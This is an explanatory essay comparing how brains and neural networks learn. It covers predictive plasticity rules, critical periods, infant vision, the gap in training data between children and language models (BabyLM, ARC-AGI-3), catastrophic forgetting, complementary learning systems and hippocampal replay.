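The predictive term, −dr/dt, opposes changes in the neuron's activity by weakening active synapses when activity rises and strengthening them when it falls. On its own, it would lead to collapse. The Hebbian term, (λ/σ²)(r − r̄), resembles BCM with the neuron's average activity as the threshold, and it keeps the neuron's responses to different inputs distinct. Dividing by the variance makes this term strong when the neuron's activity varies little and weak when it varies a lot, which prevents both collapse and runaway growth.

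Rearranging the equation gives a BCM-like threshold that moves with the rate of change:

θ = r̄ + (σ²/λ) dr/dt

Suppose that r̄ is 1, σ² is 0.5, λ is 1 and the current activity is 2. If the activity is steady, the threshold is 1 and active synapses strengthen. If the activity is rising at 3 units per unit of time, the threshold is 2.5 and active synapses weaken.

A test on a single neuron with two inputs shows what the predictive term adds. One input was +1 or −1 plus a little noise, depending on which of two clusters the data came from, and the cluster seldom switched. The other input was fresh noise at every moment. The rule favours the feature that changes least from moment to moment relative to its overall variance. The mean squared change is about 0.02 times the variance for the cluster input and 2 times for the noise, whatever the noise's amplitude, so the neuron learned the cluster.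 Oja's rule favours the feature with the largest variance, so a neuron using it learned the noise instead once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 1.

For networks with many neurons, Halvagal and Zenke added a term that stops neurons in a layer from duplicating one another, which inhibitory neurons might do in the brain. They treated two altered versions of one photograph, for instance with different cropping and colours, as successive moments. On STL-10 the local rule reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 72.5% when backpropagation trained the whole network on the same objective and 31.6% for a classifier working directly on the pixels. Accuracy fell to 27.0% without the predictive term, and neurons in every layer became inactive without the Hebbian term. These scores are not comparable with CLAPP's, because the networks and image processing differed.

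The simulations calculated each neuron's mean and variance from a batch of images shown together. A real neuron could estimate them only from its own past activity, and accuracy fell when the researchers used estimates from earlier batches.

### Does the rule match plasticity data?

In 2008 Nuo Li and James DiCarlo reported an experiment in which a monkey moved its gaze towards an object that had appeared off to one side. When the object appeared at one location, the experimenters always swapped it for another during the eye movement. Neurons in IT that had preferred the first object gradually lost this preference at that location, and some reversed it, but they kept it at a second location, where the experimenters made no swap. Halvagal and Zenke's network reproduced this change, which came from both weaker responses to the preferred object and stronger responses to the other one.

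This result is hard to reconcile with CLAPP. The monkeys' neurons linked the images seen before and after a saccade, whereas CLAPP pushes the responses to those images apart. To account for it, the rule would need a signal that distinguishes a saccade to a new object from one that brings the same object into the centre of vision.

Latent predictive learning also produces spike-timing curves, although nobody fitted it to them. Halvagal and Zenke simulated 100 pairings of input and spike at ten per second, with the receiving neuron held near its firing threshold. When the neuron's recent activity had varied little, they obtained the curve that Bi and Poo measured. More variance weakens the Hebbian term, so as variance increased the curve became symmetrical and then reversed. With the interval fixed at 10 milliseconds and a moderate average firing rate, pairings in which the spike came before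 the input weakened the synapse at low pairing rates and strengthened it at high ones, as in experiments.

The match is only qualitative, and it is a lenient test because the rule can produce many different curves. The rule could fit both Bi and Poo's curve and the reversed one from the striatum if the variance can differ between the two preparations. As noted earlier, the classic curve may not occur at natural calcium levels. The rule also predicts that a neuron's timing curve should reverse if experimenters first make its activity fluctuate strongly. This prediction is more valuable because an experiment could prove it wrong.

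### Activity before sight

Some training begins before the animal can see. Bursts of spontaneous activity spread in waves across the retina before its light-sensitive cells work properly. In primates this happens before birth, and in mice mostly after birth but before the eyes open. Neighbouring cells in one eye fire together and the two eyes fire at different times, so a Hebbian rule can use the waves to sharpen the brain's map of the retina and to separate the inputs from the two eyes.

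The waves may also prepare the visual system for specific patterns of motion. In 2021 Michael Crair's group reported that, shortly before mice open their eyes, the waves tend to travel in the direction that the scene will later move across the retina as the animal walks forward. Disrupting this pattern impaired the later development of neurons that respond to the direction of motion. A rule that learns from successive moments could therefore start learning from the waves, although they contain no objects to recognize.

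### Critical periods in animals

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens. When they reopened it months later, the eye was largely healthy, but few neurons in the visual cortex responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect. The time when such deprivation does lasting damage is called a critical period. Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, which suggests that the two eyes compete for cortical neurons.

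Inhibitory cells help to open this period. Takao Hensch and colleagues found that mice with unusually weak inhibition did not enter it until they received a drug that strengthens inhibition, and the drug worked even in adults. The cells mainly responsible are fast-firing inhibitory neurons. As they mature, a mesh of sugars and proteins known as a perineuronal net forms around many of them and seems to help close the period. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the nets in adult rats with an enzyme, and closing one eye then shifted the cortex's responses towards the other eye, as it does during the period.

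Vision that starts too early also disrupts how cortical neurons develop, according to *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*. This might contribute to the poor motion perception of some very premature babies, even those without brain injury, but these babies differ from full-term babies in too many other ways to be sure.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

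Artificial networks have no inhibitory cells or perineuronal nets, yet they can have critical periods too. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones, roughly imitating a cataract and its removal. If the blur lasted beyond an early phase of training, the network remained less accurate however long it trained on sharp images. The same blur did much less harm when it came later in training.

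*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces critical periods to the depth of the network, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information. To see how these combine, suppose that two eyes carry the same signal, with variance 1, and each adds its own noise, with variance 0.1. The network has to reproduce the signal. If the second eye stays closed, the pathway from the first learns a total strength of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. When the second eye opens, little error remains for its pathway to correct. The slope of the loss with respect to that pathway's strength has a size of only 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, compared with 1 at the start of learning if both eyes had been open.

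If that pathway is a single weight, it grows at this reduced rate and the eyes eventually even out. If it is a chain of three weights, each at 0.1, the slope for each weight is also multiplied by the other two, so recovery starts 100 times more slowly. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, so learning may effectively stop before the second eye recovers.

This explains why a critical period needs no special biological switch. The nets and inhibitory cells still matter, because dissolving the nets restores plasticity in adult animals. Brains may have evolved ways to control a limit that deep learning systems run into anyway. It is also hard to predict when the limit will arrive. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work found critical periods early in training but had no systematic way to identify the epoch.

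### Blurred vision and the order of experience

Newborns see poorly, and in 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this helps them. Blur hides fine detail, so the visual system first learns from coarse patterns spread over large areas, which are useful for recognizing faces. Children who have dense cataracts removed late miss this stage, since their first clear images are sharper than a newborn's, and they often have lasting difficulty with faces. But they also went without patterned vision for months or years, so the deprivation itself might cause the difficulty.

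In simulations reported in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, a network that first trained briefly on blurred images gained an early advantage in learning basic categories, such as dog or car. It kept this advantage throughout that training and after it moved on to finer distinctions.

This seems to contradict Achille's result, but the two experiments differ in how long the blur lasted and what they measured. A short blur may steer a network towards coarse features while it can still learn fine ones, whereas a long blur may last until it no longer can. People with congenital rod monochromacy have only low-resolution vision from birth. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* reports that they read and recognize faces about as well as people with normal sight do in dim light. Lifelong blur therefore doesn't prevent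 high-level vision from developing, but this isn't evidence that starting with blur improves it.

The order of experience can therefore help networks learn, but the benefit of starting with blurred images depends on the task and on how long the blurred period lasts. The evidence that order matters is stronger for shorter timescales. When Halvagal and Zenke shuffled the images so that successive ones were unrelated, their learning rule did no better than a purely Hebbian one.

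### Are infants building general-purpose representations?

A foal can walk on the day it is born, while most humans take about a year. But humans are born relatively late in the sequence of brain development, according to a comparison of 271 developmental events across 18 mammals. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) draws on this comparison to reject the traditional explanation that human babies are born early, with immature brains, because their heads must fit through the birth canal.

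Cusack and colleagues propose instead that infants learn in a similar way to foundation models, which are large networks that first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data and can then adapt to many tasks with little further training. Infants would first build general representations from what they see, hear and feel, and only later connect these to words and actions. Large artificial networks benefit most from such a start, because without it they can overfit to a single task. The human brain is very large, so it may benefit in the same way. The theory predicts that infants' learning should look self-supervised at first and shift towards supervised learning from the end of the first year.

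Cusack's group has since used fMRI to scan awake babies, 130 at around two months and 66 at around nine months, while they looked at pictures from 12 categories (*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*). By two months, activity in the ventral visual cortex already distinguished the categories, and low-level features alone didn't explain this. The lateral occipital cortex, which lies earlier in the pathway and helps adults perceive objects, showed no such organization at either age. The pathway therefore doesn't mature strictly from simple features to complex ones, as it would under a bottom-up curriculum. Cusack suggests in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that the lateral occipital cortex may need input from reaching and grasping.

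The babies' brain responses resembled the responses of trained networks more than those of untrained networks. This was true of both supervised and self-supervised networks, so the comparison doesn't identify the brain's learning objective. A related analysis by O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025), *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, found that a network trained on one child's head-camera video matched two-month-olds' brain responses better than a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The web-trained network matched adults' responses better. The two networks differed in the amount of data as well as the viewpoint, and both learned from images paired with words, which two-month-olds barely understand.

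These results don't show that the babies had learned the categories. Their brain activity could also resemble a trained network's if evolution had built similar distinctions into the cortex, and Cusack's group leaves open how much is innate. Scans of newborns, or of babies with different visual experience, would be more informative.

Cusack and colleagues also acknowledge that macaques have a much shorter helpless period but quite similar visual representations, which is a difficulty for their theory. Slow motor development could also have other causes, such as the demands of walking on two legs. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, dispute that infants are passive learners. Babies choose where to look long before they can walk, so they can influence which examples they learn from, whereas a network in pre-training usually receives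 whatever its designers supply.

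## How much experience people and networks need

Infants learn to recognize objects in months and to speak in a few years. A language model needs far more words than any child hears. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance, so one that needs a thousand examples is a thousand times as sample-efficient as one that needs a million. This ratio depends on the unit of data, what the learner knows at the start and the level of performance required. Changing the unit can reverse whether people or networks rank as more efficient.

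### Words heard and words read

Researchers usually compare experience by counting words. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 if the people nearby say little. At those rates, a child has heard between 16 million and 156 million words by age 13. Reading two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year.

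Engineers measure training text in tokens, which include punctuation and pieces of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. The table uses that figure to compare the training sets Frank lists with the number of words a 13-year-old has heard.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of the upper estimate | Multiple of the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 2,400 | 24,000 |
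| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Industry model, size known from a leak | 3.6 trillion | 17,000 | 170,000 |

According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate of 12 million words a year, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

Part of the gap in experience exists because models learn to do more. Trillions of tokens also teach a model law, medicine and programming, which no 13-year-old has mastered. Frank adds that researchers usually give models complex reasoning tasks and give children simple ones with a lot of support. He still expects a gap to remain after fairer tests, because adults can pass most of the tests that models take after hearing and reading far less language. Even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

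### Sight, evolution and prompts

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. At 13 waking hours a day, that adds up to about 280 terabytes from one eye over 13 years, about 70 times the 4 terabytes that Chinchilla's trillion tokens take up.

But most of those bits are redundant. Staring at a wall for a minute delivers 75 megabytes and teaches almost nothing. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so language can't require large amounts of visual data, although these children still connect words to the world through touch and hearing.

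The starting point is harder to quantify. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a language model usually starts from random weights. It may be fairer to compare a model's whole training with evolution and childhood together, and then compare what an adult and a trained model can each learn next. Trained models do well on the second comparison because they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only with very large training sets, so it doesn't explain how a child acquires the same flexibility from so little language.

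### Experiments with small amounts of data

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known test of learning from one example, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A person saw a single drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for a standard convolutional network and 8.0% for a network designed to compare pairs of images.

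The researchers' own program had an error rate of only 3.3%. It treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes, and it had learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually draw and join strokes. That result supports the idea that good prior knowledge explains one-shot learning. Backpropagation may also be able to supply such knowledge, since in 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues used it to train a network with a reported error rate of 1.5% on Omniglot.

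In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. The child wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, recording 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours in that period. Their network learned to match frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four images, it chose the right image 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test.

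The test images came from the same child's video, which made the task easier. On photographs of objects against a plain background, accuracy fell to about 35%. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network trained by backpropagation can connect some nouns with objects from a toddler's view of the world. It provides little evidence about verbs, grammar or conversation.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, covers grammar. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 100 million words in a little over eight years. The match with childhood is rough, because only 39% of the first round's text was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The rules also allow ten passes through the text and don't limit computation,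 according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). A model in the larger track can process a billion words.

One of the main tests presents two nearly identical sentences and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. In 2023 the winner of the 100-million-word track was right about 85% of the time. Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, did about as well, so many thousands of times more data made almost no difference on this narrow skill. The organizers also found that training models on easier text first, as a child's experience might suggest, mostly didn't help.

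The 2025 BabyLM round ranked models separately for performance on language tasks and for resemblance to people. The task winner in the 10-million-word track learned by predicting hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

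A model can score well on grammar tests and still imitate a child poorly. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with limits on processing and experience meant to match a child's. The model did not make the kinds of errors children make while learning.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

These experiments measure learning from a fixed collection of data. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how quickly a player works out a new environment. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the test, says the games use only basic notions such as objects,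 gravity and symmetry, and avoid words and cultural symbols.

The unit of experience here is the action. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and zero if it doesn't finish. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. This is the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The foundation's own equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum. Within a game, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A model that completes three of five levels at the human rate scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

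The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, ten on each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The often repeated claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

Models' scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves. The scores below are for games that the foundation keeps private, except The Decoder's figure, which is simply the score in the official harness.

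| Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official at launch | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Official | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, low reasoning effort | Standard | 17.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, high effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it used one setting to keep the reasoning and another to condense older material so it still fit in memory. ARC Prize replied that its scores are meant to compare models without special settings from their makers.

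ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter harness is probably closer to the human test, since people also remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

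In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games, but by this measure they did not.

There are two reasons to be cautious in drawing conclusions about learning from this result. First, Astra's developers could have trained it on similar games, since the 25 public ones had been available for months. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, and one Gemini model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not included. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, which limits any advantage from such training but does not rule it out. Second, the games are deterministic and have fixed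 goals, unlike most of what a child has to learn.

The action count also leaves out everything before the first move, both Astra's training and a human player's decades of life. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so backpropagation has produced a system that can learn new games without further weight changes, and in fewer actions than people need. Slow weight changes can thus lead to fast learning later, provided that enough experience comes first. The unexplained part of human efficiency is how children need so much less experience.

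### What innate structure can and cannot supply

Some animals need hardly any experience. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to looming shapes. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much of animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, and that this wiring has to pass through what he called a genomic bottleneck.

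The genome is a bottleneck because it is too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, and specifying one target among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is more than 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which has about three billion letters worth two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The genome can therefore only encode rules for wiring, which have to work across many circuits.

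Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial version of this bottleneck. A small "genomic" network receives labels for two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so it can generate all the weights of a much larger network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, has a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, so a genomic network with 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output needs only 630 connections. Shuvaev and colleagues found that large networks generated this way could perform well before any training of their own, and that on harder problems the compression also helped them learn related tasks.

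This is good evidence that a small genome could give a brain a useful start. It's weaker evidence about language. A baby can learn whichever language it grows up with, so the genome can't contain the vocabulary. At most, it could provide a brain that learns languages easily. The experiment also used gradient-based training as a stand-in for evolution, so it doesn't test how brains learn after birth.

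### Architecture without training

Among other things, the genome may supply a good architecture. Johns Hopkins University researchers showed pictures of people, animals and objects to untrained networks. According to Press.lv, enlarging a transformer barely brought its activity closer to the brain's, while the activity of convolutional networks began to resemble that of human and other primate brains, as if the networks had already trained extensively. The researchers concluded that the right architecture matters more than the amount of data.

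That conclusion applies to how closely a network resembles the cortex, not how well it performs. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched human V1 better than one trained by backpropagation. But it classified 10.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than guessing, against 75.0% for the trained network. The match with V1 was also weak, with a correlation of only 0.053. In IT, the comparison included four learning rules but could not distinguish the networks, whose accuracy ranged from 10.0% to 75.0%. Architecture clearly contributes to how cortex-like a network looks, but neither study measures how many training examples it saves.

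### Better data and better objectives

A learner that chooses its own data can, in principle, need far fewer examples. To locate a boundary between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly placed examples, but only ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Babies choose where to look, as Zettersten and colleagues stress, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards the same skill. But most problems can't be halved so neatly, and a child has limited control over what adults say.

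Frank suggests that the speech children hear may also be better data, because adults simplify it and children take part in the conversation. He cites the success of training chatbots on human feedback, but that training comes after trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so it's weak support for a claim about efficiency. In 2024 Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Frank tested whether child-directed speech is better data by training models on it and on other text. The child-directed speech was not especially valuable, and they concluded that the child's "learning algorithm" is probably much more efficient than current methods. Deep Paper's *The Data Gap* also presents the question as a choice between the data and the learning algorithm.

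In that choice, "learning algorithm" covers everything except the words the child hears. It includes innate structure, architecture, the other senses, the objective and the rule by which synapses change. Evidence that the difference lies in the learner therefore doesn't show that it lies in the learning rule.

The case for better objectives is more direct, because several BabyLM winners improved their results by changing what the model had to predict while keeping backpropagation. But the gains were modest compared with the thousands-fold gap in experience between people and networks, and they came from the same architectures and texts that every entrant could use.

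### How much comes from the learning rule

So far, nobody has shown that any part of the gap comes from the learning rule. To do so, researchers would have to train two networks with different rules but the same architecture, data, objective and starting weights, and count how many examples each needs. The image comparisons described earlier come close to this design, and in most of them the alternatives do worse than backpropagation when trained on the same data.

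The main exception is prospective configuration, whose advantage on small training sets is disputed. No result of this kind comes close to a tenfold reduction in the data needed, let alone the factor of thousands between a child and a language model.

The learning rule may still matter. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with a child's amount of data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture, optimizer and initialization. The optimizer determines how gradients become weight changes, so a different learning rule could matter most when the dataset is small. Brains also combine several kinds of learning, including fast storage of single events in the hippocampus, and an experiment with one rule would miss that combination.

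Researchers could test this with BabyLM by training the same model on the same 10 million words with backpropagation and with a rival rule, then seeing which needs less text to reach a given score. The optical experiment with direct feedback alignment doesn't answer the question, because it was designed to test hardware, not data efficiency.

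## Memory, sleep and learning without forgetting

People can remember a single event for years, which helps them learn from little experience. A network trained by backpropagation usually processes each example many times, mixed with all the others. If it trains only on something new, it can lose most of what it learned before. This failure is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

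### Why new learning erases old

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network by backpropagation on the 17 sums in which one of the digits is a one. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five learning trials on the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old sums had fallen from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by 15.

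They also tried the network on a 1959 experiment in which Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had volunteers learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that gave the same first words new partners. People who had mastered the second list could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right, as McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) note in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*.

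The cause is that the network stores everything in the same weights. Take one output unit that adds up its weighted inputs. Pattern A activates inputs 1 and 2, and pattern B activates inputs 2 and 3. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output for A is 1, which is correct. The output for B is 0.5 and should be 0. Gradient descent on B changes only the weights from active inputs, so it lowers the second and third weights by 0.25 each. B's output is now right, but A's has dropped to 0.75 because A also uses the second weight. In general, for a unit like this,

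change in A's output = change in B's output × (x_A · x_B) / (x_B · x_B)

where x_A and x_B are the two input patterns and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The fraction measures how much the patterns overlap, and here it is one half.

Hebbian rules cause interference too, because they change the synapses of whichever neurons are active and so disturb any memory that shares those synapses. In 1990 Chris Kortge blamed backpropagation for interference and modified it, but French explains that the modification worked by reducing the overlap between patterns. Prospective configuration, described earlier, may reduce interference by changing the weights differently from backpropagation.

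If A and B had no overlapping inputs, learning one could not damage the other, but it could not help it either. French had proposed "sharpening" the hidden activity by raising the most active units a little and lowering the rest. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns, but networks with such sparse codes tend to generalize worse.

Alternating between the patterns avoids this forgetting. If the network in the example keeps alternating between A and B, A's error after each turn on B falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and then to 0.016. The weights approach values that are right for both patterns, although the patterns overlap as much as before.

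### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues suggested that the brain interleaves its memories similarly, using two learning systems. Their theory, complementary learning systems, starts from evidence about amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., by removing large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His older memories and intelligence seemed intact, and he could still learn skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

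In the theory, the hippocampus stores each event quickly in a sparse code, in which few neurons are active and each responds to a particular combination of features. If 5% of neurons are active in each of two unrelated patterns, only about one in 20 of the neurons active in one is also active in the other. The dentate gyrus, an area at the entrance to the hippocampus, helps give similar events different patterns. Behavioral timescale plasticity is one process that could store such a pattern after a single event. Connections among neurons in area CA3 then let part of the pattern reactivate the rest.

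The neocortex uses overlapping codes and changes its synapses a little at a time. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) give two reasons why it has to learn slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, so small steps average over many samples. Second, the best change to one connection depends on all the others, so the signals that guide each change are weak and noisy early in learning.

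The hippocampus can reactivate its stored patterns and, through them, the cortical activity of the original event. Each reactivation changes the cortex slightly. Reactivated events are mixed with other experience, and this interleaving prevents catastrophic forgetting in the cortex.

McClelland and colleagues showed the benefit of mixing new facts with old ones, using a network that had learned about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin alone, the network learned it fast but began to treat other animals as swimmers that couldn't fly, especially other birds. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, the network learned it much more slowly but with almost no interference.

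The theory also explains why damage to the hippocampus affects recent memories more than old ones. In three experiments on rats and monkeys, animals remembered better when the damage came long after learning than when it came soon after. In two of them, animals whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance. A memory that only faded would not improve with a longer delay, so some change must have made it less dependent on the hippocampus. This change is called consolidation. In some severe human cases, memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

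### Which memories the cortex takes over

Consolidation isn't always slow. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and their colleagues spent weeks teaching rats which flavours of food went with which places in an arena. The rats could then learn a new pairing in one trial, and they still remembered it after their hippocampus was damaged two days later. According to the original theory, cortical learning that fast should have disrupted what the rats already knew.

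McClelland (2013) replied in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*. He found that a network like the one in the penguin simulations could learn new facts quickly and without interference if they agreed with what it had already learned. Only conflicting facts caused catastrophic forgetting. The 2016 revision of the theory therefore treats cortical learning as fast for information that fits an existing knowledge structure, or schema, and slow for information that doesn't. This change keeps the theory viable but makes it harder to test, since researchers need an independent definition of a schema before they can predict how fast a memory will consolidate.

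Other memories seem to stay in the hippocampus permanently. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue this is useful because memories contain noise. In their model, a "teacher" network stands for the environment, a "student" for the cortex and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. The notebook stores the teacher's examples immediately and replays them to the student, which learns from them by gradient descent.

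A single connection shows why unlimited replay can hurt. Suppose that its ideal strength is t, and that one stored example suggests t plus some noise. Replay moves the connection from zero towards the remembered value and stops a fraction s of the way there. If t varies around zero with variance S and the noise has variance 1, the average squared error on new examples is proportional to

(1 − s)² S + s²

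which is smallest at s = S/(S + 1). When S is 4, the best stopping point is 80% of the way, and full consolidation raises the error from 0.8 to 1. When S is 0.05, full consolidation gives an error of 1, but leaving the connection alone gives only 0.05.

The full model behaved similarly. With a perfectly predictable teacher, more replay always helped, but with a noisy one, the student first improved and then got worse as it memorized the noise. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates memories only to the extent that this improves generalization. The notebook keeps the details, so they remain stored when consolidation stops.

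Some patients with hippocampal damage can recall public events and famous faces but not episodes from their own lives. The theory explains this by differences in how predictable these memories are, but that predictability is judged after the fact. The brain would also need a way to decide when to stop consolidating. Sun and colleagues suggest that it could hold back a few memories from replay and check whether its predictions for them are still improving, as engineers do with a validation set. The next step, according to Janelia Research Campus, where several of them work, is to test whether the theory can predict how much a memory consolidates.

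*Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* offers an alternative explanation based on wiring. It models consolidation as a transfer from fast-learning pathways to slower cortical ones that keep memories longer. Limits on this transfer can leave some memories dependent on the hippocampus for life, without the brain having to judge which memories are useful.

### Replay and sharp-wave ripples

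All these theories depend on the hippocampus reactivating past experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 50 and 100 neurons at once in area CA1 of rats that explored an enclosure and then slept elsewhere. Pairs of cells that fired together during exploration also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep before. Later recordings showed whole sequences of place cells firing again in order, which is what neuroscientists usually mean by replay.

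Much of this replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast, nearly synchronous firing that last about a tenth of a second. They occur in quiet wakefulness and in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of sleep. They usually start in CA3 and spread through CA1 to the entorhinal cortex, and from there they can reach the rest of the cortex. Kumaran and colleagues put replay at about 20 times the speed of the original experience. At that speed, two place cells that fire 300 milliseconds apart while the animal is running would fire about 15 milliseconds apart in replay, close enough for plasticity that depends on spike timing.

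Replay favours places where the animal found a reward, and sometimes joins parts of different routes into a path the animal has never taken. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that by replaying some events more than others, the hippocampus can give rare but important events more influence on the cortex than their frequency alone would.

Wannan Yang, György Buzsáki and colleagues reported in 2024 how the brain might choose which events to replay. They recorded many CA1 neurons in mice that ran repeatedly through a maze for a reward. The population's activity drifted slightly from one run to the next, so the researchers could tell which runs a later ripple resembled. The runs replayed in ripples while the mouse paused for its reward were also replayed most during sleep. Waking ripples may therefore tag an experience for consolidation, but something else, such as the mouse's alertness on those runs,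 could have caused both the waking and the sleep replay.

None of these recordings shows that replay improves memory. Exploration strengthens synapses between cells that fire together, and any later burst of activity would tend to make the same cells fire together again, whether or not this is useful.

### Disrupting and cueing replay

Interventions are better evidence than correlations. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) trained rats in a maze with eight arms, three of which always held food. In the hour after each session, a computer detected ripples and cut them short with a brief electrical pulse. A control group received the same pulses slightly later, outside the ripples. The rats whose ripples were cut short performed worse than the controls over the following days, so the pulses alone did not cause the difference.

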